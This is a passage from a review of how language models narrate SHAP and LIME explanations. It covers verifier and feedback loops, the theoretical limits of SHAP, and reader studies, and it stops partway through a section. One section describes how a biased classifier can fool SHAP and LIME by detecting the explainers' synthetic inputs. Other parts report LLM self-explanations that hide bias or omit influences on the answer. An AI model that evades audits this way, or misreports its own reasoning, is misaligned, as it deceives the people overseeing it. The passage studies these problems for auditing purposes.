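Of 1,300 texts by four language models, 1,296 passed, and the other four failed only because they lacked a closing bracket. Klymenko then read 50 of the accepted texts and judged four of them unfaithful. All four came from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a small model that had written 20 of the 50. Three of them described growing noise in an instrument as a constant bias. Two other texts misused a correct number, reporting the 40 seconds the detectors took to decide as the time a value had been stuck.

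A text can also pass with very little content. The smallest model cited a measurement from the evidence in only 14% of its accepted texts, and mostly restated what the cause means.

Mermigkis and colleagues had a second language model, the verifier, accept or reject each text, and compared its verdicts with their own annotations. The best pair was gpt-oss as the writer and Qwen3 as the verifier. According to the results table, Qwen3 rejected 182 of 209 faulty texts and 18 of 731 good ones (the paper's main text gives 164 instead of 182). By the table's figures, 22% of the texts written were faulty, compared with under 4% of those accepted.

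A poor verifier can be worse than none. DeepSeek-R1 rejected only 32 of the same 940 texts, and 23 of those were good. Its accuracy was 76%, lower than the 78% that accepting every text would have given.

Mermigkis and colleagues also returned 65 faulty texts to the writer with the verifier's objections, for up to ten rounds. The verifier accepted 63 or 64 of them, depending on the pair of models. This took about three minutes per explanation. The verifier alone decided when a text was correct, so some accepted texts may still have been faulty.

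*PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) makes the text easier for ordinary code to check. The narrating model has to put tags around every feature value, SHAP value and change in probability, so that a program can find each number and compare it with the explainer's output. The program also checks that the text mentions every feature changed in a counterfactual. A text that fails goes back for revision, up to ten times.

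On diabetes and loan data, 96% to 99% of the first drafts had correct numbers, and 80% to 95% mentioned every changed feature. After revision, all of them had correct numbers, and 97% to 99% mentioned every changed feature. Between 1% and 5% of cases never met all the requirements, which included style, so a system like this still needs a fallback.

Vineis and colleagues left correctness out of their reader survey because they consider it guaranteed by design. But as they describe it, the guarantee covers only the tagged numbers, not the words around them. "Savings (−0.12) raised the risk" could therefore pass the check because the number is right, even though a negative value means that savings lowered the risk. The program also accepts deviations of up to 0.05. If this limit is absolute rather than relative, the program could accept +0.02 for a true SHAP value of −0.02, even though the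 sign is wrong.

### Error reports, advice and style edits

He and Martens compared several ways of telling a narrating model what to fix. They started with the 100 texts by DeepSeek-V3-0324 described earlier, which covered 20 cases from each of five datasets (football, credit, school results, diabetes and stroke) and discussed four features each. Five language models then rewrote the texts in two rounds to correct them, with the SHAP table still in the prompt.

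In every design, an extraction model reads the text and a program reports errors, such as "Feature savings contains an error in value". Two designs add advice on how to fix each error, for example by changing a positive influence to a negative one or moving a sentence. The advice comes directly from code or from a language model that summarises the code's output. The last two designs also include a coherence agent, a language model that suggests edits to make the text flow better. It receives the narrative but not the SHAP table.

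With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the number of texts with at least one reported error changed as follows:

| Feedback | Start | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | Final rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error report only | 30 | 6 | 3 | 99.0% |
| Advice, summarised by a language model | 30 | 13 | 9 | 96.0% |
| Advice, from code | 30 | 10 | 8 | 96.0% |
| Summarised advice and coherence edits | 30 | 20 | 28 | 86.0% |
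| Advice from code and coherence edits | 30 | 22 | 25 | 87.8% |

The vaguest feedback worked best, partly because detailed advice can recommend the wrong fix. In one text about a student, the four features were in the right order, but the sentence about the least important one began with "most critically", so the extraction model ranked that feature higher. The advice was to reorder the sentences and change nothing else. They were already in order, so Claude left the text as it was.

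When Claude received only an error report, it was free to change the wording. In a football text, it added phrases such as "second most impactful", which made the ranking clearer to the extraction model. Some texts still flagged under the other designs were arguably correct all along. Taking these into account, He and Martens judged the three designs without coherence edits about equally good.

The coherence edits lowered rank agreement on four of the five datasets when the advice came from code, and on three when a language model summarised it. For example, the coherence agent suggested grouping all the factors in an applicant's favour, which reads better but breaks the order of importance. The designs with a coherence agent also kept rewriting texts that were already correct, whereas the others stopped as soon as they found no error.

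### Other models, majority voting and longer texts

Plain error reports worked for Claude but not for every model. In the table below, the number before the slash is how many of the 100 texts still had a reported error after two rewrites. The number after the slash is the same count when the five models vote on what each text claims.

| Language model | Error report only | Summarised advice | Advice from code | Summarised advice and coherence | Advice from code and coherence |
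|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 / 1 | 9 / 6 | 8 / 6 | 28 / 23 | 25 / 20 |
| GPT-5 | 6 / 4 | 9 / 7 | 10 / 8 | 25 / 17 | 24 / 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 / 15 | 5 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 21 / 23 | 24 / 32 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 / 7 | 8 / 3 | 5 / 8 | 47 / 40 | 41 / 39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 / 15 | 13 / 7 | 12 / 8 | 28 / 26 | 35 / 27 |

DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama did much better with explicit advice than with error reports alone. Of the 14 texts that DeepSeek failed to fix from error reports, 10 stayed wrong because the report was too vague. He and Martens suggest that Claude and GPT-5 are better at going back to the SHAP table and finding the right answer themselves.

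Majority voting lowered the error count in every design for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but in none for DeepSeek. In Claude's runs, He and Martens found 18 texts that the majority had misread, 13 of which DeepSeek had read correctly. When DeepSeek was the narrating model, voting therefore replaced its readings with less accurate ones. Voting changes the feedback as well as the final score, so a lower count can mean better texts, fewer false alarms or both.

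He and Martens also tried texts about eight features, using advice from code:

| Language model | Final rank agreement, four features | Starting rank agreement, eight features | Final rank agreement, eight features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 97.8% | 78.3% | 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.0% | 75.0% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 98.0% | 72.9% | 80.8% |
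| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.0% | 65.6% | 80.4% |

Signs were less of a problem, with final agreement between 96.8% and 99.3%. Measured rank agreement depends on the extraction model. In the starting column, the five models' estimates differ by almost 13 percentage points, even though all five read the same 100 texts.

More rounds of rewriting made little difference for most models. After nine rewrites of the four-feature texts, again with advice from code, 27 texts across the five models had reported errors. Of these, He and Martens attributed 23 to the extraction model misreading the text and the other four to confusing advice.

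### Why the drop from 30 to 3 is hard to interpret

The starting texts came from the worst of four runs, so an ordinary first draft would contain fewer errors to remove. The drafts' rank agreement also depended on which model wrote them. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote its own first drafts, it was 98% before any correction, compared with about 91% for the older DeepSeek texts when the same model read them.

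We also can't tell how much of the improvement came from the error reports, because all five designs include them. Claude received an older model's text together with the SHAP table, and might have fixed many errors even if the prompt had just asked for a careful revision.

The larger problem is that the extraction model both guides the rewriting and produces the score. Suppose 40 of the 100 starting texts contain an error, and the extraction model detects 30 of them. If the narrating model fixes all 30, the reported number of faulty texts falls to zero, but ten remain.

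Repeated checks can also let an error through by chance. If the extraction model misses a particular error 10% of the time, independently at each reading, and the narrating model never fixes it, the chance that the error passes at least one of three checks is

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.27$$

The designs without coherence edits stop at the first pass, so this text would count as correct.

He and Martens did not look for such missed errors, and they rely on a validation by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues that used texts whose errors were easy to catch. There is good evidence that rewriting removes the errors the extraction model can detect. To find out how many other errors remain, someone has to read a sample of the accepted texts, as Klymenko did, or at least score them with an extraction model that took no part in the rewriting.

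### A reviewer for each audience

The system by Musicco and colleagues, which writes for clinicians, patients and data scientists, relies on a language model as its reviewer. The reviewer compares each text with the fixed record of the case and assesses five things:

- whether the record supports every claim
- whether the directions and relative sizes match the SHAP values
- whether the text describes the model's behaviour without turning it into a diagnosis or a cause
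- whether it avoids advice on treatment, prognosis or lifestyle
- whether the language suits the audience

The reviewer scores the text from 1 to 5 and either accepts it or requests a revision. It can send the task back to the model that planned the text, the model that wrote it, or both. The process ends after at most two revisions, even if the reviewer has not accepted the text.

Musicco and colleagues give one example where this worked. A text for a patient listed all the main features under a heading about why the model had predicted a stroke. But hypertension and gender had negative SHAP values in this case, so they had lowered the predicted risk. The reviewer gave the text a 2 and told the writer to separate the features that raised the risk from those that lowered it.

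The finished patient texts nevertheless had the lowest sign agreement of any system in the comparison when GPT-5.4-mini read them:

| Texts | Sign agreement |
|---|---|
| Full system, for clinicians | 100% |
| Full system, for data scientists | 100% |
| Full system, for patients | 69.8% |
| Single prompt for patients, Qwen | 99.2% |
| Single prompt for patients, Gemma | 99.1% |

Musicco and colleagues don't explain this gap. The patient texts avoid numbers and use cautious language, so GPT-5.4-mini may have had trouble telling which direction they described. But a patient could have the same trouble, and some of the directions may be wrong. The LLM judges still ranked these texts first for patients, ahead of the single-prompt texts that matched the SHAP signs almost perfectly, so directions need a separate check even when such a judge rates a text highly.

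The patient texts also depart from the SHAP order by design. On average, they list features that a patient can change, such as body mass index, 0.62 places higher than the SHAP order does, and features such as age 0.31 places lower. A strict rank check would reject many of these texts. A developer who wants this order should turn off the rank check for patients and make sure the text doesn't present the first feature as the most important.

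### Preventing errors while the text is being written

Templates prevent many errors without a later check. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses them to explain text generated from a source document. A program inserts the passages with the highest attributions into fixed sentences, so the explanation can't cite a passage that the explainer didn't select.

A more flexible method is to have a language model write sentences with placeholders, which code then fills in. The model might write "Your savings of [savings] [savings effect] the risk", and the code would insert "$3,000" and "lowered". This prevents the model from inventing the amount or reversing the direction of the effect, but it can still put the loan's placeholder in the sentence about savings or add a false reason after the sentence.

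*Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) distinguishes this from constrained decoding, which intervenes while the model is writing. A language model produces text one small piece at a time and scores every possible next piece. Constrained decoding changes these scores so that the model can't choose a forbidden piece. For instance, if the SHAP value for savings is negative, a program could block "raised" after "Your savings" and allow "lowered".

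The constraint would have to cover the whole phrase "lowered the risk", not just the word "lowered", because "Your savings lowered your chances of approval" contains the permitted word but has the wrong meaning. Constraining the whole phrase makes the result more like a template. Pratama and Tseng suggest forcing the narrating model to respect the supplied signs in this way, but leave it for future work.

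Constrained decoding is better at enforcing a format than at making the content correct. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), it sometimes put the wrong content in a valid final-answer field for a maths problem. An explanation's "direction" field could likewise be valid but give the wrong direction, unless the program also restricts the field to the sign in the SHAP table.

Preventing errors works best for facts the code already has, such as numbers, signs and the order of features, while later checks are more useful for sentences the language model writes freely. A loan refusal could combine the two, with code writing the list of reasons and a language model adding a short introduction. If the introduction failed a check, the system could delete it and the applicant would still get the reasons.

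### Legal requirements

Pratama and Tseng note that refused loan applicants in most jurisdictions have a right to know why, and that regulators want to know whether the stated reason is the real one. Vineis and colleagues quote the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and add that the EU's AI Act requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems. An amendment has since postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Explanations therefore have to be both accurate and understandable. Yet a letter explaining a refusal can pass every check and still mislead. In Pratama and Tseng's data, the loan grade already reflects whether an applicant has defaulted before. Their model relies heavily on the grade, so the past default ranks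 only sixteenth of 17 features by SHAP value. A letter based on the largest attributions would leave it out, and the applicant would not learn that it had affected the decision through the grade.

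## Whether the attributions and the text are true of the model

If the attribution table misrepresents the model, a text with perfect rank, sign and value agreement will misrepresent it too.

This can happen even if the SHAP values are exact. Suppose a credit model predicts a default risk of 30% for every homeowner, with or without savings. For renters, it predicts 10% with savings and 90% without. If the four groups are equally common, the average prediction is 40%. For a homeowner with savings, the SHAP calculation is:

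| Order | Home ownership adds | Savings add |
|---|---|---|
| Home, then savings | 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 | 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 |
| Savings, then home | 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10 | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0 | −0.10 |

A narrating model could write that savings lowered the risk by 10 points and that owning a home made no difference, which would match the table exactly. But the applicant's risk would still be 30% without the savings, and it would be 10% if the applicant rented and had the same savings. Home ownership is the only feature that could change this prediction on its own, yet its SHAP value is zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs similar examples, including one in which the features and predictions are continuous numbers.

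### Where a SHAP table can go wrong

SHAP values depend on the background data, the records that an explainer uses to fill in unknown features. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the background average. Suppose the predicted risk falls by half a percentage point for every $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $45,000. If the background is all applicants, with an average of $40,000, income lowers the risk by 2.5 points. If the background is only approved applicants, with an average of $60,000, income raises the risk by 7.5 points. Both values are correct, but a reader could misinterpret either one if the text doesn't name the comparison group.

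Like perturbation tests, the explainer can produce records that can't exist. In Pratama and Tseng's credit data, the loan as a share of income is a separate feature. If the explainer replaces the $92,000 income of their audited applicant with someone else's $40,000, the share should rise from 100% to 230%, but it stays at 100%. The credit model was never trained on such a record, but its output still counts towards the SHAP values.

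An explainer can avoid this by drawing the missing values only from records that fit the known ones, but it can then credit a feature the model doesn't use if that feature is correlated with one it does use. Suppose a model uses only income, and savings always rise in step with income. Knowing the savings then reveals the income, so each feature gets half the attribution, although changing the savings alone would not change the model's output. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that even exact SHAP values can be inconsistent when one feature largely duplicates another.

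Correlated features also help explain why retraining a model can change the ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives the example of income and debt-to-income ratio, where either can rank first about half the time. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable attributions of this kind. The title refers to a proof that if two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, any fixed ranking of that pair must be wrong about one of the models, though each model's own attribution table can still be right.

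The last source of accidental error is sampling. Explainers usually try only some of the possible combinations of features, and they use a limited number of background records, 200 in the credit study. If a feature's contribution varies between background records with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of its average is

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.014$$

In the audited case, the attribution for age (−0.009) could then easily have the wrong sign, but the attribution for the loan amount (+0.33) is too large for that.

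### Hiding bias from SHAP and LIME

A company can also exploit the artificial records. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that discriminate entirely on race or gender but whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. Each combines a biased classifier, a harmless one that relies on an unrelated feature, and a detector trained to distinguish real records from the altered ones that explainers create. The system gives the biased answer if the detector classifies a record as real, and the harmless answer otherwise.

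The table shows how often the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanation. The last column shows how often the version built to fool SHAP still gave the biased classifier's answer on real cases:

| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Biased answer kept (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Violent crime by community | 100% | 100% | 75% |
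| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version built to fool LIME kept the biased answer in every test case. SHAP was harder to fool, especially when the harmless classifier used two features instead of one. The success rate then fell to 67% on the reoffending data and 71% on the crime data. Slack and colleagues explain that SHAP's local accuracy property tends to spread the attribution over several features, so race keeps some of it.

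In one LIME explanation, the attack changed race's weight from −0.42 to 0. A narrating model given the second table would write that race had no influence, which matches the table but is false, because the decision depended only on race. Comparing the text with the table could not reveal the error. An auditor could compare the system's answers for real people of different races, or change only the race in a real record and run the system again. The detector would probably classify the changed record as real, since everything else in it is the same.

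### What the impossibility theorem proves

Honest developers face a more general limit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a feature's attribution reveals what would happen if that feature changed. Their theorem covers methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for SHAP's local accuracy. Linearity means that in a model without interactions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's part of the formula.

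Suppose someone uses a SHAP value to decide whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's risk. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of recognising a model in which the risk would rise, and specificity the guaranteed chance of recognising one in which it would fall. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin flip also achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the SHAP value guarantees nothing better than guessing.

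Two models predict risk from income alone. Both predict 50% for one applicant and 40% on average, so income has a SHAP value of +0.10 in both. Near this applicant's income, the predicted risk rises with income in one model and falls in the other. The SHAP value can't distinguish them because it compares the applicant with people whose incomes may be very different. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible model can combine any attribution with any behaviour near the applicant.

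The theorem applies to neural networks but not to linear models, which aren't flexible enough. It describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. In almost all of these tests, SHAP was close to random guessing, both at predicting the direction of the change in output and at identifying features that made little difference. LIME and simple gradients (the slope of the output at that point) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

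The theorem limits what a reader can infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as SHAP. It doesn't show that SHAP values are miscalculated. "Your income accounts for 10 points of the difference from the average" can be true in both models above, but "A higher income would raise your risk" is true in only one, so it can't be inferred from the table. *The Attribution Impossibility* misstates the result as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP satisfies both.

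Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many changed inputs instead. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on the watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. But checking a specific claim, such as "a loan of $10,000 would lower your risk", takes only one more run.

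### Replies from SHAP's defenders

In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, from the newsletter Mindful Modeler, Christoph Molnar, who wrote a book on SHAP, argues that a method should be judged by whether it does more good than harm, and that a scenario in which it misleads is not enough reason to abandon it. Measuring the good and harm would require a representative sample of actual uses, which nobody has. In Molnar's experience, different methods usually give a coherent picture of the same model.

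Molnar argues more specifically that plotting the SHAP values of many cases against a feature recovers the slope of a linear model and the curves of an additive one. This is true and doesn't conflict with the theorem. But a narrative about one applicant draws on only one point of that plot, which doesn't show whether the curve rises or falls there. Molnar also acknowledges that interactions make the values harder to interpret. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) take a similar view of the simple cases but caution against using Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

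*The Explanation Game* (2025) defends Shapley values but not the way SHAP uses them. It blames the expected prediction, the quantity that SHAP divides among the features, and proposes a replacement based on logic. The homeowner example shows why a different quantity can help. Suppose $v(S)$ is the share of cases in which the prediction stays at 30% when the features in $S$ are fixed. It is 0.5 with nothing or only savings fixed, and 1 with home ownership fixed. Home ownership now gets 0.5 and savings get 0, which correctly identifies the feature that settles the prediction. But these numbers no longer show by how many points each feature raised or lowered the risk, so a narrating model would have to describe them differently.

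Even a better quantity can't preserve everything about a model in one number per feature. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that with three or more features, models with the same Shapley values can differ in which order of adding features raises the output fastest.

### SHAP and LIME on the same credit model

Pratama and Tseng measured how far SHAP and LIME agreed about their credit model, using 100 applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME. The two lists of the ten most important features had eight in common. Much of that overlap would be expected by chance, because there were only 17 features. Two random lists of ten would share about six on average, and eight or more about 5% of the time.

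SHAP and LIME agreed less clearly on the order of the eight features they shared. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.43, meaning that they ordered 20 of the 28 pairs the same way and eight differently. The p-value was 0.18, so agreement this strong could easily be due to chance. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. By contrast, when Pratama and Tseng compared the SHAP feature rankings for the five models in their system, tau averaged 0.78.

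Both explainers may be right, because they measure different things. But the system averaged their scores and passed the top four features to the narrating model. Pratama and Tseng point out that averaging two conflicting rankings produces a third ranking that doesn't reflect a consensus. A text based on it could reasonably name the features that both explainers scored highly, but it shouldn't rank them by importance.

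They also measured how often each feature had its more common sign across the 100 applicants:

| Feature | Share with the more common sign |
|---|---|
| Loan as a share of income | 79% |
| Loan for a business venture | 79% |
| Loan grade | 76% |
| Renting | 63% |
| Loan amount | 59% |
| Income | 53% |

Even without interactions between features, the sign of income's attribution usually depends on whether an applicant's income is above or below the average, so a split near 50% is expected. Pratama and Tseng describe the 53% split as close to a coin flip and treat it as a weakness of the attributions, but it doesn't show that the sign is unreliable for any particular applicant. They accept that some of the changes in sign are real interactions, for example if income raises the risk when the loan is large and lowers it otherwise.

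To decide what the text should state, a developer has to find out why the sign changes:

| Reason | Check | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants are on different sides of the average | Compare their incomes with the average | "Your above-average income lowered the risk." |
| Income interacts with the loan | Change the loan in this record and recompute | "With a loan this large, your income raised the risk." |
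| Sampling error | Recompute with new background records | "The direction of income's effect is uncertain." |

The credit model itself was also unstable. When Pratama and Tseng changed the inputs very slightly (a strength of 0.01 on their scale), the predicted risk moved by 7.8 percentage points on average and by 33 at most. Two almost identical applicants can therefore receive different explanations that are both true, and a text about one of them shouldn't suggest a general rule.

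### Deleting what the explanation names

A deletion test doesn't use the table. It is a perturbation test that removes the features or passages an explanation names as important. In the homeowner example, removing the savings leaves the risk at 30%, which shows that the text is misleading. Deletion can create unnatural inputs, so a good test compares the result with that of random deletions of the same size.

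Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, ran such a test on transcripts of mathematics lessons. Models scored the quality of the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7 in segments of 15 minutes. For eight small models trained on this task, SHAP gave each sentence an attribution. Nine large language models scored the same transcripts from a prompt and then listed the ten sentences that had mattered most. The researchers deleted the top ten sentences one by one and had the same model score the transcript again each time. The table shows the average change per deletion for the six models they also tested with random deletions:

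| Model | Who chose the sentences | Chosen sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.0329 | 0.0082 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.0219 | 0.0075 |
| DeBERTaV3 large | SHAP | 0.0049 | −0.0064 |
| Qwen3 235B | the model itself | 0.0388 | −0.0036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | the model itself | 0.0174 | −0.0076 |
| Mistral Small | the model itself | 0.0033 | 0.0016 |

These figures don't support Bueno and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the language models' own choices. The largest change came from Qwen3's own choices, and the average change was almost the same for the eight small models with SHAP (0.018) and the nine language models (0.017). The changes are also small. Deleting all ten sentences Qwen3 chose lowered its score by about 0.4 points on average.

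Raw changes are hard to compare between models whose scores vary by different amounts. Across transcripts, DeBERTa's scores had a standard deviation of 0.16, while Mistral's had one of 0.77. The total change was about 0.3 standard deviations for DeBERTa and 0.04 for Mistral, which favours SHAP in this pair.

The study's better evidence comes from testing the sentences chosen by SHAP and by the language models on the same small models. Deleting SHAP's choices moved the score much further than deleting a language model's. But the language models had been asked about their own scores, not those of another model. Nobody computed SHAP values for the language models, so the study can't show whether SHAP would have explained Qwen3 better than Qwen3 explained itself. The two methods had only one or two of their ten sentences in common.

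The small models were also poor at the task. Their average error was 0.96 to 1.00 points, no better than the 0.96 from giving every transcript the same score. A teacher may learn very little about good feedback from a SHAP explanation of such a model, even if the explanation is faithful.

### Contradicting the explanation

Deletion doesn't work if the reason given was never in the input. *FaithLM* (2024), the first version of a paper on explanations by language models, gives the example of a model asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The model answers no and explains that similar poles push each other away, but the question contains no such statement to delete.

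The method instead adds the opposite statement, that similar poles pull each other closer, and asks again. If $f(X)$ is the model's output for the question $X$, and $\neg E$ is the opposite of the explanation $E$, the score is

$$f(X) - f(X \mid \neg E)$$

In the example, the answer changes to yes, so the explanation counts as faithful. The system then uses these scores to rewrite explanations for up to 20 rounds, stopping early if the answer changes. In tests on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2, this produced higher scores than just asking for an explanation. The published version, also called *FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), adds a theoretical argument that the score is a sound measure of faithfulness.

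In the magnet example, a model that follows its prompt will probably answer yes when told that similar poles attract, even if its first answer came from a memorised fact and not from the stated rule. The test would then show that reversing the rule can change the answer, but not that the model used the rule the first time. Rewriting explanations to raise their scores might therefore favour those whose opposites are persuasive. The test also needs a model that takes text as input, so it can't check a narrative about an ordinary credit model.

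In *How (un)faithful are explainable LLM-based NLG metrics?*, Terentowicz, Lango and Dusek (2025) tested whether language models that grade other texts explain their scores faithfully. They altered the passages an evaluator had marked and checked whether its final score changed. Several popular evaluators did not consistently give faithful explanations, so developers who use LLM judges to check narratives shouldn't rely on the judge's stated reasons without testing them.

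### When the explained model is a language model

For a language model, the natural features are tokens, the words or word pieces in its input. Tokens are much harder to remove than a loan amount, because deleting "not" can reverse a sentence and most words mean little without their neighbours. A long reply also has no single score, so a developer has to choose a number to explain, such as the probability that the answer is "no".

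The amount of computation is a further obstacle. A common way to estimate SHAP values is to reveal the features one at a time, in many random orders. Each order takes one more run of the model than there are features, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes 100,100 runs for 100 orders. Treating 50 sentences as the features reduces this to 5,100, but the result no longer shows which words mattered. Bueno and colleagues used sentences partly for this reason, and note that the computation required limits the practical use of Shapley methods for large language models.

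Asking a model to explain its answer takes only one more run, but the reply is new text rather than a measurement of what influenced the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compared the concepts that such explanations present as influential with those that actually influenced the answer. Some explanations hid the model's bias in a test of social bias, and some misrepresented which evidence had affected the answers to medical questions. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested 62 models and found that larger ones gave more faithful explanations.

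However, written reasoning that omits an influence on the answer may still be faithful. One popular test adds a hint that changes the model's answer and counts the written reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) reports that, for some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed this test was rated faithful by other measures. Allowing longer replies raised the share that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings, so a lack of space caused some of the apparent unfaithfulness.

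## What readers gain from the text

Readers can like a text without learning anything from it, so researchers need to test several outcomes separately. For a text about a refused loan, the main ones are:

| Outcome | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Liking the text | Ask readers whether it is clear, convincing or useful |
| Understanding the attributions | Ask which feature raised the risk most, and compare the answers with the SHAP table |
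| Predicting the model | Change the applicant's income and ask what the model would now predict |
| Relying on the model only when it is right | Mix right and wrong predictions, and count how often readers follow each |

Liking is the easiest to measure, and most of the evidence is about it.

### Liking the text

Martens and colleagues showed 66 members of the public an overview of the features and a story by GPT-4 about why a model had made a prediction. They found the story convincing 93.2% of the time, but they had no SHAP values to check it against. Thirty-six data scientists who did have the SHAP values found the stories convincing 77.8% of the time. Both groups also rated the stories in other ways, and the data scientists did so twice, once for their own use and once for a general audience:

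| Share who agreed | Public | Data scientists, own use | Data scientists, for a general audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to interpret | 92.4% | 61.1% | 91.7% |
| More confident of understanding | 79.7% | 38.9% | 91.7% |
| Faster to understand | 87.5% | 44.4% | 88.9% |
| Would like to use | 92.2% | 61.1% | 83.3% |

In a survey about misclassified photographs, 82 people wrote their own explanation of each mistake and then compared it with one by GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given the part of the picture that had changed the classifier's answer, people found its text at least as convincing as their own 75.4% of the time. When GPT-4 had to guess the part, the figure was still 66.8%. Martens and colleagues also report a tenfold gain in speed, but they compared the 68 seconds people took to write an explanation with the 5 seconds they took to judge one.

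People can even prefer a text that is wrong. In a study by Feustel and colleagues of conversations about credit and diabetes, lay readers rated GPT's answers 3.94 out of 5 for usefulness and the template answers 2.49. They also preferred GPT's answers for SHAP explanations in particular. Experts found GPT's answers more useful too, but rated its SHAP explanations 2.35 for factual correctness, compared with 4.55 for the templates. The designers had flipped the SHAP chart so that positive bars always pointed towards the good outcome, and GPT sometimes failed to account for this and got the direction wrong.

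Some surveys don't compare the explanations with an alternative. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports written from SHAP values increased their trust in a model that detects abnormal heartbeats. All 12 rated the same reports, so we can't tell whether the wording, the SHAP values or the predictions increased their trust.

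*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports a better controlled test, in which 128 people saw seven charts from different explainers, once without text and once with a text by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most. An earlier run with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o had similar results.

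None of the questions had a right answer, so the study shows only that people felt they understood more. The texts also went beyond explaining the chart. The prompt included a request for any known accuracy improvements, and according to the text about a faulty circuit board, such heatmaps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. People who saw only the chart did not get this figure, which could increase trust by itself. The circuit board was one of the two cases with the largest gains.

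The rise in perceived understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust. But the same people gave both ratings at the same time, so a good general impression of the text could have raised both.

### Understanding the attributions

The credit survey in which 68 people struggled with SHAP plots did have right answers. Martens and colleagues asked each of its four questions twice, once with a plot and once with a story:

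| Question | Story alone | Plot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Say how a change in two features would probably affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Decide on the loan (share who agreed with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The first is so large that the stories almost certainly helped, but how much they helped is uncertain. Each question was about a different applicant in the two formats, so one case may have been easier than the other. The prompt for the stories also asked GPT-4 to end with a summary, so readers may just have picked the answer that resembled it. Doing so is useful if the story is accurate, but readers would repeat a false story equally well.

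People took about 10% longer with the stories. Martens and colleagues suggest that the extra time was useful, because slower readers were significantly more accurate with stories but not with plots. However, the estimated gain per second was almost the same for both (0.00059 and 0.00061 on the scale of their analysis), so there is no sign that extra time helps more with a story.

In these surveys, Martens and colleagues did not ask people to predict the model's output for a new applicant, check whether they noticed errors in a story, or measure whether they followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. The last question in the table measures agreement with the model, which is desirable only when the model is right.

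Another problem with the second question is that SHAP values can't generally show what would happen if a feature changed, as Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) asked people a very similar question about a SHAP chart and counted "cannot tell from this explanation" as the right answer. A story could therefore raise scores on the second question by encouraging an inference that Xuan and colleagues count as a mistake.

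Xuan and colleagues tested whether a conversation could prevent such mistakes. Their 316 participants looked at explanations of a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. Half saw SHAP charts, and half saw curves showing how the score changes as one feature varies. Within each half, one group got only the chart and a short note. A second group could also ask a language model questions, and it told them when the chart couldn't answer one and why. In those cases, the language model also gave a third group an explanation that could answer the question, using numbers calculated by ordinary software.

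Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the language model. Four could be answered from the chart and six could not. The table shows the share of correct answers:

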